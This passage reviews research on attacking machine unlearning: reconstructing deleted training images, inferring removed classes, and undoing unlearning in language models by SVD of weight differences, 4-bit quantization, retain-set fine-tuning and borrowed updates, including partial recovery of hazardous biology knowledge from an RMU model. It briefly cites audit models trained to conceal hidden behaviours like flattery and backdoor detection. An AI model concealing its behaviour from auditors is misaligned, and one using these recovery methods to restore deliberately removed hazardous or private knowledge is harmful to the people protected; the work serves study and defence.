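A deleted image is easy to reconstruct when the update is a single gradient step on that image alone. But developers usually train on the retain set at the same time, so Δ mixes the forget gradient g with the retain gradient. An attacker who matches one image's gradient to this mixture is partly fitting retained images. Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) found in *WARP* that direct inversion reconstructs images poorly in this case, and they designed a filter to isolate g.

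The filter assumes that retained images produce gradients in similar directions before and after unlearning, while the directions specific to the forgotten image are prominent only before. The attacker computes gradients for 100 training images in both models. For each layer of each model, they find enough leading directions to account for 90% of the gradients' total squared size. They then remove the part of Δ that lies along the unlearned model's leading directions and keep only the part of the remainder that lies along the original model's.

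Suppose the weight space has three directions. Gradients have a component along the first in both models, along the second only in the original model, and along the third in neither. If Δ is (−5, 3, 1), removing the unlearned model's direction leaves (0, 3, 1), and then keeping only the original model's directions leaves (0, 3, 0), the estimate of the forget gradient. The first step also removes any part of the forget gradient along the first direction. In a real network, much of the forget gradient could be lost this way, because each layer's filtered gradient is a combination of at most 100 sample gradients, while a layer can have millions of weights.

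Maheri and colleagues tested reconstruction on ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs, with a ResNet-18 classifier. They unlearned one image at a time by gradient ascent with retain-set training, and averaged the results over 100 images. The attacker knew the image's label and searched only among images that a pre-trained generator could produce. The filter raised the average PSNR from 8.3 to 10.7 decibels and reduced the average squared pixel error from 0.17 to 0.10. At that error, a typical pixel is still wrong by about a third of the brightness range.

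The generator makes these results harder to interpret, because an attacker who knows that the deleted photograph showed a goldfish can generate a plausible goldfish without using Δ. The filter's improvement shows that Δ adds some information about the particular image, but the results tables include no comparison with an attacker who has only the generator and the label.

### Moving the weights without changing predictions

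*WARP* also proposes a defence, which relies on the fact that many different sets of weights give a network the same predictions. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by 0.5, replaces any negative result with zero, and passes the result on with a weight of 2. Doubling the incoming weight to 1 and halving the outgoing weight to 1 leaves the output unchanged. If unlearning had moved the incoming weight from 0.50 to 0.47, the published weight after doubling would be 0.94. The entry in Δ would then be +0.44 instead of −0.03, and most of it would be unrelated to the deleted image.

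Maheri and colleagues used this rescaling, with random factors for the neurons, in their reconstruction test. In most of their other tests, they used a version that alternates with the unlearning steps. This version changes each layer's weights only in directions that barely affect the layer's response to retained data. Within those directions, it shrinks the forget-set gradients and moves the weights further from the original. The gradients matter because images with larger gradients in the original model were easier to identify after unlearning.

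Most of the evidence for the defence comes from membership inference, in which an attacker who already has an image tries to tell whether the model unlearned it or never trained on it. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen forgotten image above a randomly chosen unseen one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Test | Data and model | Unlearning method | No defence | With defence |
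|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, PSNR | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-18 | Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 10.7 dB | 7.4 dB |
| Membership from outputs, AUC | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.545 | 0.516 |
| Membership from weights, AUC | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Projected gradient ascent | 0.659 | 0.533 |
| Membership from weights, forgotten images found at 1% false alarms | Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 17.8% | 7.5% |

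The second and third rows are the basis for the paper's main claims, that the defence reduces an attacker's advantage by up to 64% when the attacker has access to outputs and by up to 92% with access to weights. Each figure is the largest reduction among six unlearning methods. In the 64% case, the advantage fell from 0.045 above guessing to 0.016, so the attack was already weak without the defence. The AUCs in the third row imply a reduction of about 79%, not 92%. The same calculation gives reductions of between 7% and 24% for the other five methods when the attacker has access to weights.

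The defence lowers accuracy by at most about one percentage point, and it did better than random noise. When Maheri and colleagues set the noise level so that the model was about as accurate as with *WARP*, the AUC from outputs was 0.650 with noise and 0.516 with *WARP*. Hu and colleagues tested a simpler defence, fine-tuning the unlearned model on 100 extra images. At a moderate learning rate, this blurred the reconstructions, and accuracy was 17% higher than without the defence. The result is better than their summary suggests, since they conclude that defences against inversion heavily reduce a model's usefulness.

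Neither defence prevents restoration, because subtracting Δ from the unlearned model still gives the original. Rescaling also leaves the unlearned model's predictions unchanged, so it can't protect against attacks that only compare the two models' outputs.

### What an attacker who knows the defence could do

Maheri and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows that the developer rescaled the neurons but not by how much. This attacker searches for the image and the scaling factors together, trying to reproduce the unlearned model's weights with one gradient step from a rescaled copy of the original model. When the search kept the factors close to 1, this attacker recovered noticeably more than the ordinary attack did. The advantage shrank as Maheri and colleagues widened the range of factors, and it disappeared at the widest setting. They explain that many combinations of image and factors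 then fit the weights about equally well.

However, the attacker may be able to estimate the factors directly from the weights instead of searching for them. Unlearning changes most weights only slightly, while rescaling multiplies all of a neuron's incoming weights by the same factor (once the scaling of the previous layer is accounted for). For example, a neuron's incoming weights might be 0.50, −0.20 and 0.80 in the original model and 0.94, −0.40 and 1.62 in the unlearned model. The ratios are 1.88, 2.00 and 2.03, so the factor is probably 2. Dividing the unlearned model's weights by 2 gives 0.47, −0.20 and 0.81, and subtracting the original weights gives the hidden update. Real neurons often have hundreds or thousands of incoming weights, which would make the estimate more reliable.

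The adaptive attack in *WARP* doesn't use this shortcut, so its failure is weak evidence that random rescaling protects deleted images. The shortcut should work best if the developer rescales only once, at the end, because rescaling between unlearning steps also changes the later gradients, and dividing by the overall factor wouldn't fully reverse that.

The version of the defence that moves weights in directions unused by retained data is probably harder to undo than rescaling, because there is no single factor to estimate. An attacker with similar data could still work out roughly which directions the defence used and ignore them. But those directions would also contain much of the information specific to the forgotten image, so the attacker might be left with little to invert. Maheri and colleagues tested their adaptive reconstruction attack only against rescaling.

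### Learning the category of the deleted data

An attacker who can't reconstruct a deleted image may still be able to identify its class. Hu and colleagues did this using only the models' outputs. For each class, they created ten artificial images that the original model classified with near certainty, then checked which class's images the model was least confident about after unlearning, compared with before. With approximate unlearning, they correctly identified nine of ten classes when the developer had removed a tenth of the class's images, and all ten when the developer had removed half. With exact unlearning, they identified three classes when a tenth was removed and seven when half was.

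*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers rarely have the original model, because companies replace it as soon as the unlearned version is ready. Its attacker has the unlearned model but not the original, and tries to identify the entire class that the developer removed. The attacker copies the unlearned model's feature-extracting layers, trains new final layers on small samples of retained and unrelated data, and compares their weights with those of the unlearned model's final layers. These weight differences are not Δ, which the attacker can't compute without the original model.

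Another version of the attack needs no training data. It generates a typical input for each class from the unlearned model and looks for a class whose predictions have an unusual pattern. Zheng and colleagues report that their attacks identified forgotten classes effectively on four standard image datasets and against five unlearning methods. However, the attacks do not identify individual images. Removing a whole class is also a severe change, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with examples of every class could simply test which one the model fails on.

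### Exposing data that the developer kept

Deletion can also affect people who never asked for it. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by a user who asks for their own data to be deleted, queries the model before and after the deletion, and uses the answers to find out whether other people's data were in the training set. For each image, the attack measures how much the model's confidence in the correct label changed. Confidence tends to change less on images that both versions of the model have memorised than on images that neither has seen. The attacker trains their own pairs of models on similar data to learn what changes to expect.

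When the developer removed 5% of the training data and retrained, the attack correctly classified 82% to 94% of images as kept or unseen, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 69% to 86% using either model's confidence alone, and using both models raised it by about 8 to 13 percentage points over the better single model. The attack was less accurate after approximate unlearning, which disturbs predictions on the kept data more than retraining does.

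Some of this gain may come from differences between any two training runs rather than from the deletion. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, retraining without 5% of the data lowered accuracy on unseen images from 81% to 67%, which is a surprisingly large drop. A control would retrain on all the data and compare that model with the original. The classifiers had also memorised their training images, classifying 100% of them correctly, which makes kept data easy to recognise. Training with differential privacy, which limits each example's influence and adds noise, left the attack little better than guessing but lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 33 to 43 percentage points.

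### Large forget sets, long updates and language models

Deleting many records at once makes each of them harder to recover. If the developer deletes several people from a linear regression, CΔ is the sum of their features, each multiplied by that person's prediction error. Suppose one person was 46 and worked 40 hours, another was 30 and worked 20, and the errors were equal. The attack returns their average, a 38-year-old who works 30 hours, which matches neither person. If the developer had deleted them one at a time and published a model after each deletion, the attacker could have recovered both records exactly.

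Deep networks provide more information for reconstruction because their gradients have far more entries, but the search has to recover all the deleted images at once. Hu and colleagues deleted 128 images in one gradient step. They show five reconstructions, selected for readability, with recognisable objects such as a cat's eye. A few people in a large forget set might therefore be exposed even if most are not.

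Updates with many steps cause a different problem, because gradient inversion compares Δ with a gradient measured at the original weights, while the later steps use gradients measured at weights that have already changed. The mismatch is worst for memorised data, where the later steps make up most of Δ. Hu and colleagues found that reconstructions became somewhat worse as they increased fine-tuning from one pass to three, particularly after exact unlearning. The filter in *WARP* can handle several steps in principle, but its derivation treats all the gradients as if they were measured at the original weights.

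Language-model unlearning usually has all these difficulties, because it involves hundreds of texts, many steps and a retain-set term. Bertran et al., Hu et al. and Maheri et al. all ran their reconstruction experiments on tables or images, and Maheri et al. leave language models to future work. Text is also harder to search for than an image, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the gradients match better, but can't change a word gradually. But changes to the embeddings can indicate which words a forgotten text contained, as the search in *TRACE* shows, and an attacker can easily check whether a candidate text is grammatical and makes sense.

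Someone with an unlearned language model may also have easier options than inversion. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) removed TOFU authors from a Llama 3 model in English and then asked about them in other languages. The model passed TOFU's statistical test for forgetting in English, Spanish and Italian, but failed it in Hindi written in its native script. This failure suggests that some information about the authors remained, though it doesn't prove that the model gave correct answers. Looking for that information required neither the original model nor the update.

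## Can the update be undone in part, or without the original?

Subtracting the whole update Δ from the unlearned model restores the original, but many people will have only the unlearned model, or only a rough idea of what changed. They may still be able to undo part of the unlearning. The amount of knowledge this recovers depends on whether the important part of Δ lies in a few or many directions, and on how far unlearning moved the weights.

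### Splitting the update into parts

Most of a language model's weights belong to matrices, each of which turns one list of activations into another. For a single matrix W, the update is a matrix ΔW of the same shape, and it changes the output for an input a by ΔW·a. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this matrix into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the input points along a direction v, multiplies the result by a number σ, and adds that much of another direction u to the output. The parts are ordered from largest σ to smallest. The rank of the matrix is the number of parts whose σ isn't zero. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have up to 4,096 such parts, but a rank-8 adapter has at most eight.

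Suppose the values of σ are 10, 3 and 1. Their squares sum to 110, so the first part makes up 91% of the squared size of the update. The stable rank is this total divided by the largest square, which here is 1.1. A value close to 1 means one part dominates. Removing the first part would remove most of the update's size, but not necessarily most of its effect. If text from the forget set never produces activations along v₁, removing that part recovers none of the forgotten knowledge.

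Some updates have a low rank because of how gradient descent works. One step on a single input vector a changes the matrix by eaᵀ, a rank-one matrix, where e is an error signal. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) show in *Watch the Weights* that many steps on the same input still add up to rank one, because aᵀ is the same in every step. Steps on many different texts add up to nearly rank one only if the inputs or the error signals are similar. An unlearning method that moves every forget-set activation to the same place should therefore produce an update of lower rank than one that lowers the probability of thousands of different sentences.

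### An update with one main direction

LUNAR, the activation-redirection method from *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection*, is of the first kind. It retrains a single matrix so that activations on the forget set move to a region where the model answers that it doesn't know. An informal 2026 forum post describes a test on Llama-2-7B after LUNAR had removed a set of synthetic legal contracts. The weight difference was nearly rank one, and removing its leading direction raised the share of forget-set questions answered correctly on the first attempt from about 5% to 100%.

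This seems to conflict with the original evaluation of LUNAR, in which subtracting the exact redirection vector failed to bring the answers back. This may be because subtracting a fixed vector leaves an error whenever a text's activations moved by more or less than that amount, while removing a direction works however far they moved along it. Removing the direction also removes whatever the original model had along it, but this is only one direction out of 4,096.

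The low rank matters most for people who have only the unlearned model, because one direction is much easier to estimate than the tens of millions of weights in the changed matrix. The same post reports partial recovery using a direction estimated only from the unlearned model's behaviour. This evidence comes from one forum post about one changed layer and one synthetic benchmark, and an update spread over many layers might be much harder to undo.

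### Leading directions in other unlearned models

Zhong and Raghunathan applied the same idea to published models without knowing the fine-tuning data. They computed the leading output directions of the weight difference in each layer, then recorded how strongly the model's activations pointed along each one during tens of thousands of ordinary conversations. They then flagged any prompt whose activations fell outside the recorded range. The table gives the results for three models that had undergone unlearning.

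| Unlearned model | How it unlearned | Flagged on the removed topic | False alarms on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter model | Fine-tuning on altered facts about the books | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Zephyr-RMU | RMU on hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.2% | 0.7% |
| Circuit breaker model | Pushing activations on harmful text away from their old values | 95.4% | 0.9% |

Someone with an original and an unlearned model could therefore often tell which prompts touch the removed topic, without having seen the forget set.

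Zhong and Raghunathan also tried to reverse the unlearning by removing the flagged directions from the activations while the model ran. For Zephyr-RMU, the WMDP biology score was 63.7% before unlearning, 31.2% after it and 56.2% with this intervention. The cybersecurity score fell from 44.0% to 28.2%, then rose to 34.3% with the intervention, and the MMLU score for general knowledge hardly changed. The paper describes the biology result as recovering 76.92% of the original performance, but that figure is the share of the lost points recovered (25.0 out of 32.5). This result required a setting sensitive enough to also flag 8.5% of ordinary prompts. With fewer than 1% false alarms, the biology score reached only 39.7%.

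The recovery supports the view that RMU mostly adds junk to the activations and leaves the knowledge in place. But the recovery was only partial, since both scores stayed below the original model's.

The Harry Potter model was easy to detect but hard to reverse. When asked about Aragog, the giant spider in the books, the steered model correctly connected him to the series, but it named R. L. Stine as the author and said the spider came from an invented planet. The model's developers had trained it on replacement facts, and removing a few directions apparently didn't remove those facts. Subtracting the full update from the weights would remove them, so either the smaller parts of Δ matter here or removing a direction from the activations is a poor substitute for changing the weights.

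Both uses need the model from before the fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the original ones. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others, so this method doesn't dependably replace the original model.

Leading directions are also a poor guide to what kind of training a model has had. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) used an adapted version of the method as a baseline for detecting fine-tuning runs that planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The baseline's AUC was 0.456, slightly worse than guessing. But the test was quite different, because it classified whole training runs instead of single prompts and used different matrices.

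### Keeping the largest part and dropping the rest

Auditors looking for hidden behaviour in models have used the opposite operation, which keeps the leading part of an update and discards the rest. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models for practising such audits. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, and was further trained not to admit to it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) cuts each weight difference down to its leading part and adds only that to the base model. The aim is to keep the hidden behaviour but remove the effect of the training that conceals it.

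The forum post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* reports a test of this technique in which the reduced model answered 15 general questions about its own quirks, and GPT-5 then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right for 85 to 98% of the models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but for only 18 to 38% of those that had learned it from example conversations. In an adapter from the first group, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2.

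The post speculates that the largest part contains the behaviour and the smaller ones contain the concealment. The gap may also exist because models trained on documents were already better at describing their behaviour. Before they learned to conceal it, 59% of them confessed, compared with 10.5% of the others.

The training of these models resembles a realistic case of unlearning, though none of them had unlearned anything. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public model on customer records by training an adapter, then trains the same adapter further to unlearn one customer's record. The company publishes only the final adapter, so outsiders don't have the original fine-tuned model, which contained the record. But they can add only the largest parts of the adapter to the public base model. If the unlearning is in the smaller parts, this would undo it without the original.

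The technique probably wouldn't work well for a single record. In the post's preliminary test on a model with 52 hidden biases, keeping one part per matrix revealed none of them, and keeping two or three parts revealed three. One customer's record among thousands would be an even smaller share of what the adapter had learned, so the cut would probably remove the record along with the unlearning.

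### Undoing unlearning by rounding

People can also undo unlearning by accident, without knowing that a model has unlearned anything. Released models usually store each weight in 16 bits, and users often compress them to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantization. In a simple version, the software takes a group of weights, finds the largest absolute value m, and rounds every weight in the group to the nearest multiple of a step

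s = m / 2ᴺ⁻¹,

where N is the number of bits.

If unlearning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.47 and the largest weight in its group is 0.8, then compressing to 4 bits gives a step of 0.1, and both values round to 0.5. The compressed unlearned model then has the same weight as the compressed original, so the update to that weight is lost. With 8 bits the step is 0.00625, so 0.50 stays the same, 0.47 becomes 0.46875, and most of the change remains.

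Rounding doesn't always erase a small change. If unlearning had moved the weight from 0.56 to 0.53, the 4-bit values would be 0.6 and 0.5, and rounding would have more than tripled the change. But this happens only when a weight crosses a rounding boundary, and unlearning usually changes weights too little for many of them to cross one.

Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, measured these changes in a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model that had unlearned news articles by gradient ascent with retain-set training. The average change was 0.00003, and 83% of the weights hadn't changed. Their 4-bit step was 0.268, about 9,000 times the average change, and more than 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value as before unlearning. That step is unusually large because they set it from the full range of the weights, which a few extreme values can stretch. Common 4-bit formats round small blocks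 of weights separately, and *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) puts the step for one such format at about 0.00084. That is still hundreds of times the typical change it estimates for an 8-billion-parameter model, which is about 0.000001.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) discovered the effect (*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*). They applied gradient ascent and NPO to the MUSE models, with and without training on the retain set, then quantized the unlearned models. With methods that protect the retain set, the models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The table shows some of their scores on the news data.

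| Model | Reciting the forget set, full precision | Reciting the forget set, 4 bits | Forget-set questions, full precision | Forget-set questions, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 20.8 | 18.5 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.0 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 50.1 |
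| NPO | 0.0 | 16.2 | 0.0 | 25.4 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 0.3 | 33.2 | 46.1 | 51.4 |

Compression also harms the original model, lowering its recitation score from 58.4 to 34.2, so the compressed original is the right baseline for the compressed unlearned models. NPO with retain-set training comes within a point of that baseline on recitation. No model in the table exceeds it, as expected if rounding cancels the update. Compression therefore restores the removed knowledge rather than amplifying it.

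Rounding also repaired some of the damage from unlearning. NPO alone had reduced the retain-set score to zero, and rounding brought it back to 27.9. The model trained with gradient ascent alone still scored zero on everything after rounding, because gradient ascent had changed the weights too much for rounding to undo.

At 8 bits, the unlearned models scored about the same as at full precision. Two 4-bit methods that use sample text to reduce rounding errors restored about as much of the removed knowledge as simple rounding did. Zhang and colleagues point out that the sample text is usually general material like Wikipedia, so reducing errors on it need not preserve changes that affect only the forget set.

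Not every method fails this way, and the results for RMU conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that compression raised an RMU model's recitation score on the Harry Potter books from 14.2 to 50.5, though unlearning had already badly damaged that model, reducing its retain-set score to zero. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), compression lowered an RMU model's score on the same books from 11.1 to 8.4, but raised the score of a model unlearned using NPO with a retain-set term from 0 to 49.2. The two RMU results might differ because RMU's settings determine how many weights it changes and by how much.

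### Updates that survive rounding

The obvious way to keep compression from undoing the unlearning is to make larger weight changes. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001 and updated only the parts of the network with the largest forget-set gradients. With NPO on the Harry Potter books, the recitation score after compression fell from 66.0 to 0, but the retain-set score at full precision also fell, from 57.0 to 46.1. With gradient ascent, the same method improved the retain-set score but left the model unable to answer general factual questions. The developer had kept the changes small to protect the model's other abilities, which larger changes tend to damage.

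In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) found the same conflict in seven unlearning methods on a newer model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Compressing the model to 8 bits was harmless, but compressing it to 4 bits restored forgotten content. No method combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to 4-bit rounding. When they varied the settings, accuracy on retained data collapsed as soon as the unlearning became robust, and further tuning didn't restore it.

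Other researchers have tried to place the changes more carefully. *Forgetting That Sticks* sets a minimum size for each change, so that every altered weight rounds to a different value. *KUDA* (2026), a method that moves activations on the forget set away from their old values, resisted recovery at 8 and 4 bits on MUSE and WMDP, but lost some general performance at 4 bits. Mishra and Mehreen instead require the unlearned model's logits on the forget set to differ from the original's by a minimum amount. They argue that this guarantees weight changes large enough to survive rounding. This seems doubtful, because thousands of tiny weight changes can add up to a large difference in the logits, and rounding could still cancel most of them.

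*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) gives a somewhat different explanation for the failures. The unlearned model is in a narrow region of weight space, where small movements in certain directions bring the forgotten text back. Rounding errors move the model out of that region. If so, a developer would need to find a wider region where the model still forgets, not just take larger steps.

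Training only adapters concentrates the update, which can also help protect it against rounding. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), this raised the compressed model's retain-set score for NPO on the Harry Potter books from 50.2 to 58.1, compared with training all the weights. For another method, it also made forget-set text stand out much less as former training data. But a low-rank update has only a few directions to remove, so it may be easier to undo with the methods described earlier. None of these experiments tested an update against both rounding and those methods.

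### Fine-tuning on retained data alone

Someone with only the unlearned model can also train it further. Earlier work on language models showed that a little fine-tuning can restore removed knowledge, but it is often unclear whether the model recovered the knowledge or worked it out again from related text. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using small image classifiers, for which they could train a comparison model without the forget set.

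In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, and made it unlearn 500 pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a model can recognise a typical aeroplane even if it hasn't trained on that picture. After unlearning, accuracy on the 500 pictures was around 50%, close to that of a model retrained without them. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on only the retain set, which excludes the 500 pictures. For several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%. The retrained model got the same fine-tuning and stayed at about 50%, so the retained pictures can't have taught the models how to classify the forgotten ones.

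The original model classified both the retain set and the forget set well. Unlearning usually harms performance on retained data somewhat, so training on that data should push the weights partway back towards their original values. As they move back, the model classifies the forgotten pictures correctly again. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on new pictures of the same kinds restored somewhat less than fine-tuning on pictures the original model had trained on, which fits this explanation.

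TAR, a method designed to prevent recovery through fine-tuning, added no protection in these tests, although it had worked for language models.

### Why a longer update is harder to undo

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for properties of the weights that predicted which models resisted. One was the length of Δ, the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned models. Methods that moved the weights only a little were easy to reverse, and those that moved them further generally resisted better. Suppose a short fine-tuning run can move the weights by at most 2 units. The run could take the weights all the way back if unlearning had moved them by 1 unit, but it could cover at most 2% of the distance if unlearning had moved them by 100.

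The other property was linear connectivity, which means that accuracy stays high at every point on the straight line between the original model and the unlearned one. Fine-tuning can then move the unlearned model back to the original without passing through a region of low accuracy, but if accuracy collapses partway along the line, fine-tuning tends to settle on the unlearned side. Accuracy collapsed between the original and the retrained model, but not between the original and a model unlearned with SCRUB, one of the methods that fine-tuning easily reversed.

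To test these ideas, Siddiqui and colleagues designed three methods to separate the unlearned model from the original. The first adds random noise to all the weights and then fine-tunes on the retain set. The second trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original. The third creates a barrier by making the model halfway between the two perform badly. The first two methods resisted relearning much better than existing ones did. The third created the biggest barrier but left the models fairly close together and resisted relearning less, so distance predicted resistance better than barrier size did.

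However, distance alone can't protect the model. Rescaling neurons, which *WARP* uses as a privacy defence, can make Δ very long without changing any predictions, and presumably without removing any knowledge. By contrast, adding noise and then fine-tuning disrupts everything the model has learned and then repairs only what the retain set supports. A long update also doesn't protect against someone who has both models.

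These image classifiers were not vulnerable to rounding. As Siddiqui and colleagues reduced the number of bits per weight, accuracy on the forget set stayed about the same until the models stopped working at around 8 bits. They suggest that language models are more vulnerable because they have many more weights, so unlearning has to change each one only slightly. A model's resistance to one kind of reversal is therefore not good evidence that it will resist another.

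The methods that resisted relearning best also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. They can also require a lot of computation. Siddiqui and colleagues gave each unlearning method up to 100 passes over the data, a third as many as the original model's training took, though their own methods already did better than the others after one pass. For a large language model, the retain set is nearly the entire training corpus, and even one pass over it could take about as much computation as training the model again. A developer would have to repair the model with a small sample of that corpus, which might not be enough to restore everything the noise had damaged.

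## Does an update taken from one model work on another?

Suppose two companies fine-tune the same public model on their own customer records, then both unlearn one woman's records at her request. The first company publishes its unlearning update as an adapter, while the second publishes only its unlearned model. Someone who wants her records from the second company could try subtracting the first company's update from the second company's model.

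Nobody seems to have published a test of whether an unlearning update taken from one language model works on another. But researchers have moved other kinds of weight differences between models, with results ranging from nearly full success to severe damage, and two experiments come fairly close to this test.

### What a borrowed update would have to do

Write A for the weights of the donor model before unlearning and Δ_A for its unlearning update. Write B and Δ_B for the same things in the target model. The unlearned target is B + Δ_B, and subtracting the borrowed update gives

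(B + Δ_B) − Δ_A = B + (Δ_B − Δ_A).

Subtracting a borrowed update restores the target exactly only if the two updates are identical. If they have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the leftover difference is 0.63 times as long as Δ_B, so the weights end up 37% closer to B. At a similarity of 0.3, the leftover is 1.18 times as long, so the model ends up further from B than unlearning left it. Subtracting only 0.3 of the borrowed update would instead bring the weights about 5% closer. Distance in weights is only a rough guide to behaviour, though. If most of the forgetting depends on a few directions, a borrowed update that matches in those directions could bring the answers back.

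If the target B never went through unlearning, subtracting A's update gives B − Δ_A, which extrapolates from B in a direction computed at A. This strengthens the knowledge only if that direction also improves recall in B. If B never learned the material, the update could help only if it contains the material itself, as it can after task-vector subtraction, where −Δ_A is the scaled weight change from fine-tuning on the forget set.

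An update is most likely to work on another model fine-tuned from the same base, as with the two companies. Both unlearning runs start from similar weights, so their updates have a reasonable chance of pointing in similar directions. An attacker gains little if the removed knowledge was already in the public base model, which anyone can download, so the risk is to knowledge that came from private fine-tuning.

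A later version of the same model family is a harder target. Suppose a developer releases version 1 openly, publishes an unlearning update for it, and later releases version 2 only in unlearned form. The original version 1 still has the removed knowledge, but version 2 may be much better at using it if it is restored. To restore it, the update from version 1 would have to cancel an unlearning run that started from different weights, after all the training between the two versions. If the developer never applied unlearning to version 2, the update would help only if it made version 2 recall the material better than it already does.

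An update can't be subtracted directly from the weights of a model with a different architecture. For example, an update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has no entries for many of the weights in a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix. Someone would first need a way to translate the update, whether the aim is to restore knowledge or to strengthen it.

### Why shared ancestry matters

Weights at the same position in two models may be unrelated, even if the models have the same shape, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. As Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, swapping two neurons along with all their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Ten neurons can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and nothing makes two training runs that start from different random weights settle on the same order.

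For example, suppose the donor model has two neurons with incoming weights of 0.50 and −1.00, and the target model has the same neurons in the opposite order. Unlearning lowers the 0.50 to 0.47 in both models. The donor's update is then (−0.03, 0), and the unlearned target's weights are (−1.00, 0.47). Subtracting the update from the target's weights gives (−0.97, 0.47). This leaves the weight that unlearning changed at 0.47 instead of restoring it to 0.50, and wrongly changes the other weight from −1.00 to −0.97.

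Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so the neuron at each position still does roughly what it did in the base model. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's entry by entry therefore makes sense.

However, an update can fail even between related models. Tang and colleagues base their unlearning method on the result that the change to a layer lies in the span of the inputs the layer received during training. If later training changes the earlier layers, this layer receives a different activation for the same sentence, and the update may no longer respond to it. Suppose a rank-one update responds to one direction, and text from the forget set produces activations of length 4 along it. If later training rotates those activations by 60 degrees, their component along that direction falls to 2 and the update has half its effect. At 90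 degrees, the update has no effect. Low-rank updates are especially vulnerable because they have few other directions that might respond to the shifted activations.

The forget sets of the two models don't have to match exactly. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) reports that subtracting a vector trained on the first Harry Potter book from Phi-1.5 also worsened the model's performance on the second book. Performance on a less closely related text dropped less. The pattern was the same for full-rank and low-rank vectors. So an update for one set of documents may partly apply to another set on the same subject, at least when the models are closely related.

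### Chat vectors

The best-known example of moving a weight difference between language models is *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023). The researchers subtracted the weights of Llama 2 from those of its chat version, which Meta had trained to follow instructions and decline inappropriate requests. They added the difference, called the chat vector, to a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that they had trained further on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese.

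GPT-4 rated the answers to 80 questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The Chinese model scored 7.03 with the chat vector, 6.13 with ordinary fine-tuning on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and answers, and 7.37 with both. The vector also lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.16 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the vector was therefore enough to transfer trained behaviour from one model to a related model in another language.

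The effect of the vector's strength depended on whether the model had already been fine-tuned. On a second Chinese model, the full vector gave a score of 7.07 and half of it gave 4.61. When that model had already been fine-tuned, half the vector worked about as well as all of it (7.89 and 7.86). Someone subtracting an unlearning update taken from another model would also be unsure what scale to use, and would have trouble identifying the right one without the forget set.

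### Moving updates between versions

*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested an update on a later version of the same model. It added the weight difference between Llama 3.0 8B and its instruction-tuned version to the base model of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on following instructions rose from 36.4% to 83.3%, slightly higher than the official instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 at 80.5%. On school maths problems, it rose from 56.6% to 79.8%, about three-quarters of the way to the official model's 86.5%. On harder competition problems, it rose from 19.3% to 29.9%, about a third of the way to the official model's 50.3%.

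On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 66.8% to 65.1%, while the official model reached 72.9%. The old update therefore transferred a way of answering much better than it transferred knowledge. Applying the 3.1 update to 3.0 did raise MMLU accuracy, from 66.7% to 70.0%. These results suggest that unlearning updates that mainly teach a model not to answer may transfer between versions more easily than those that contain facts.

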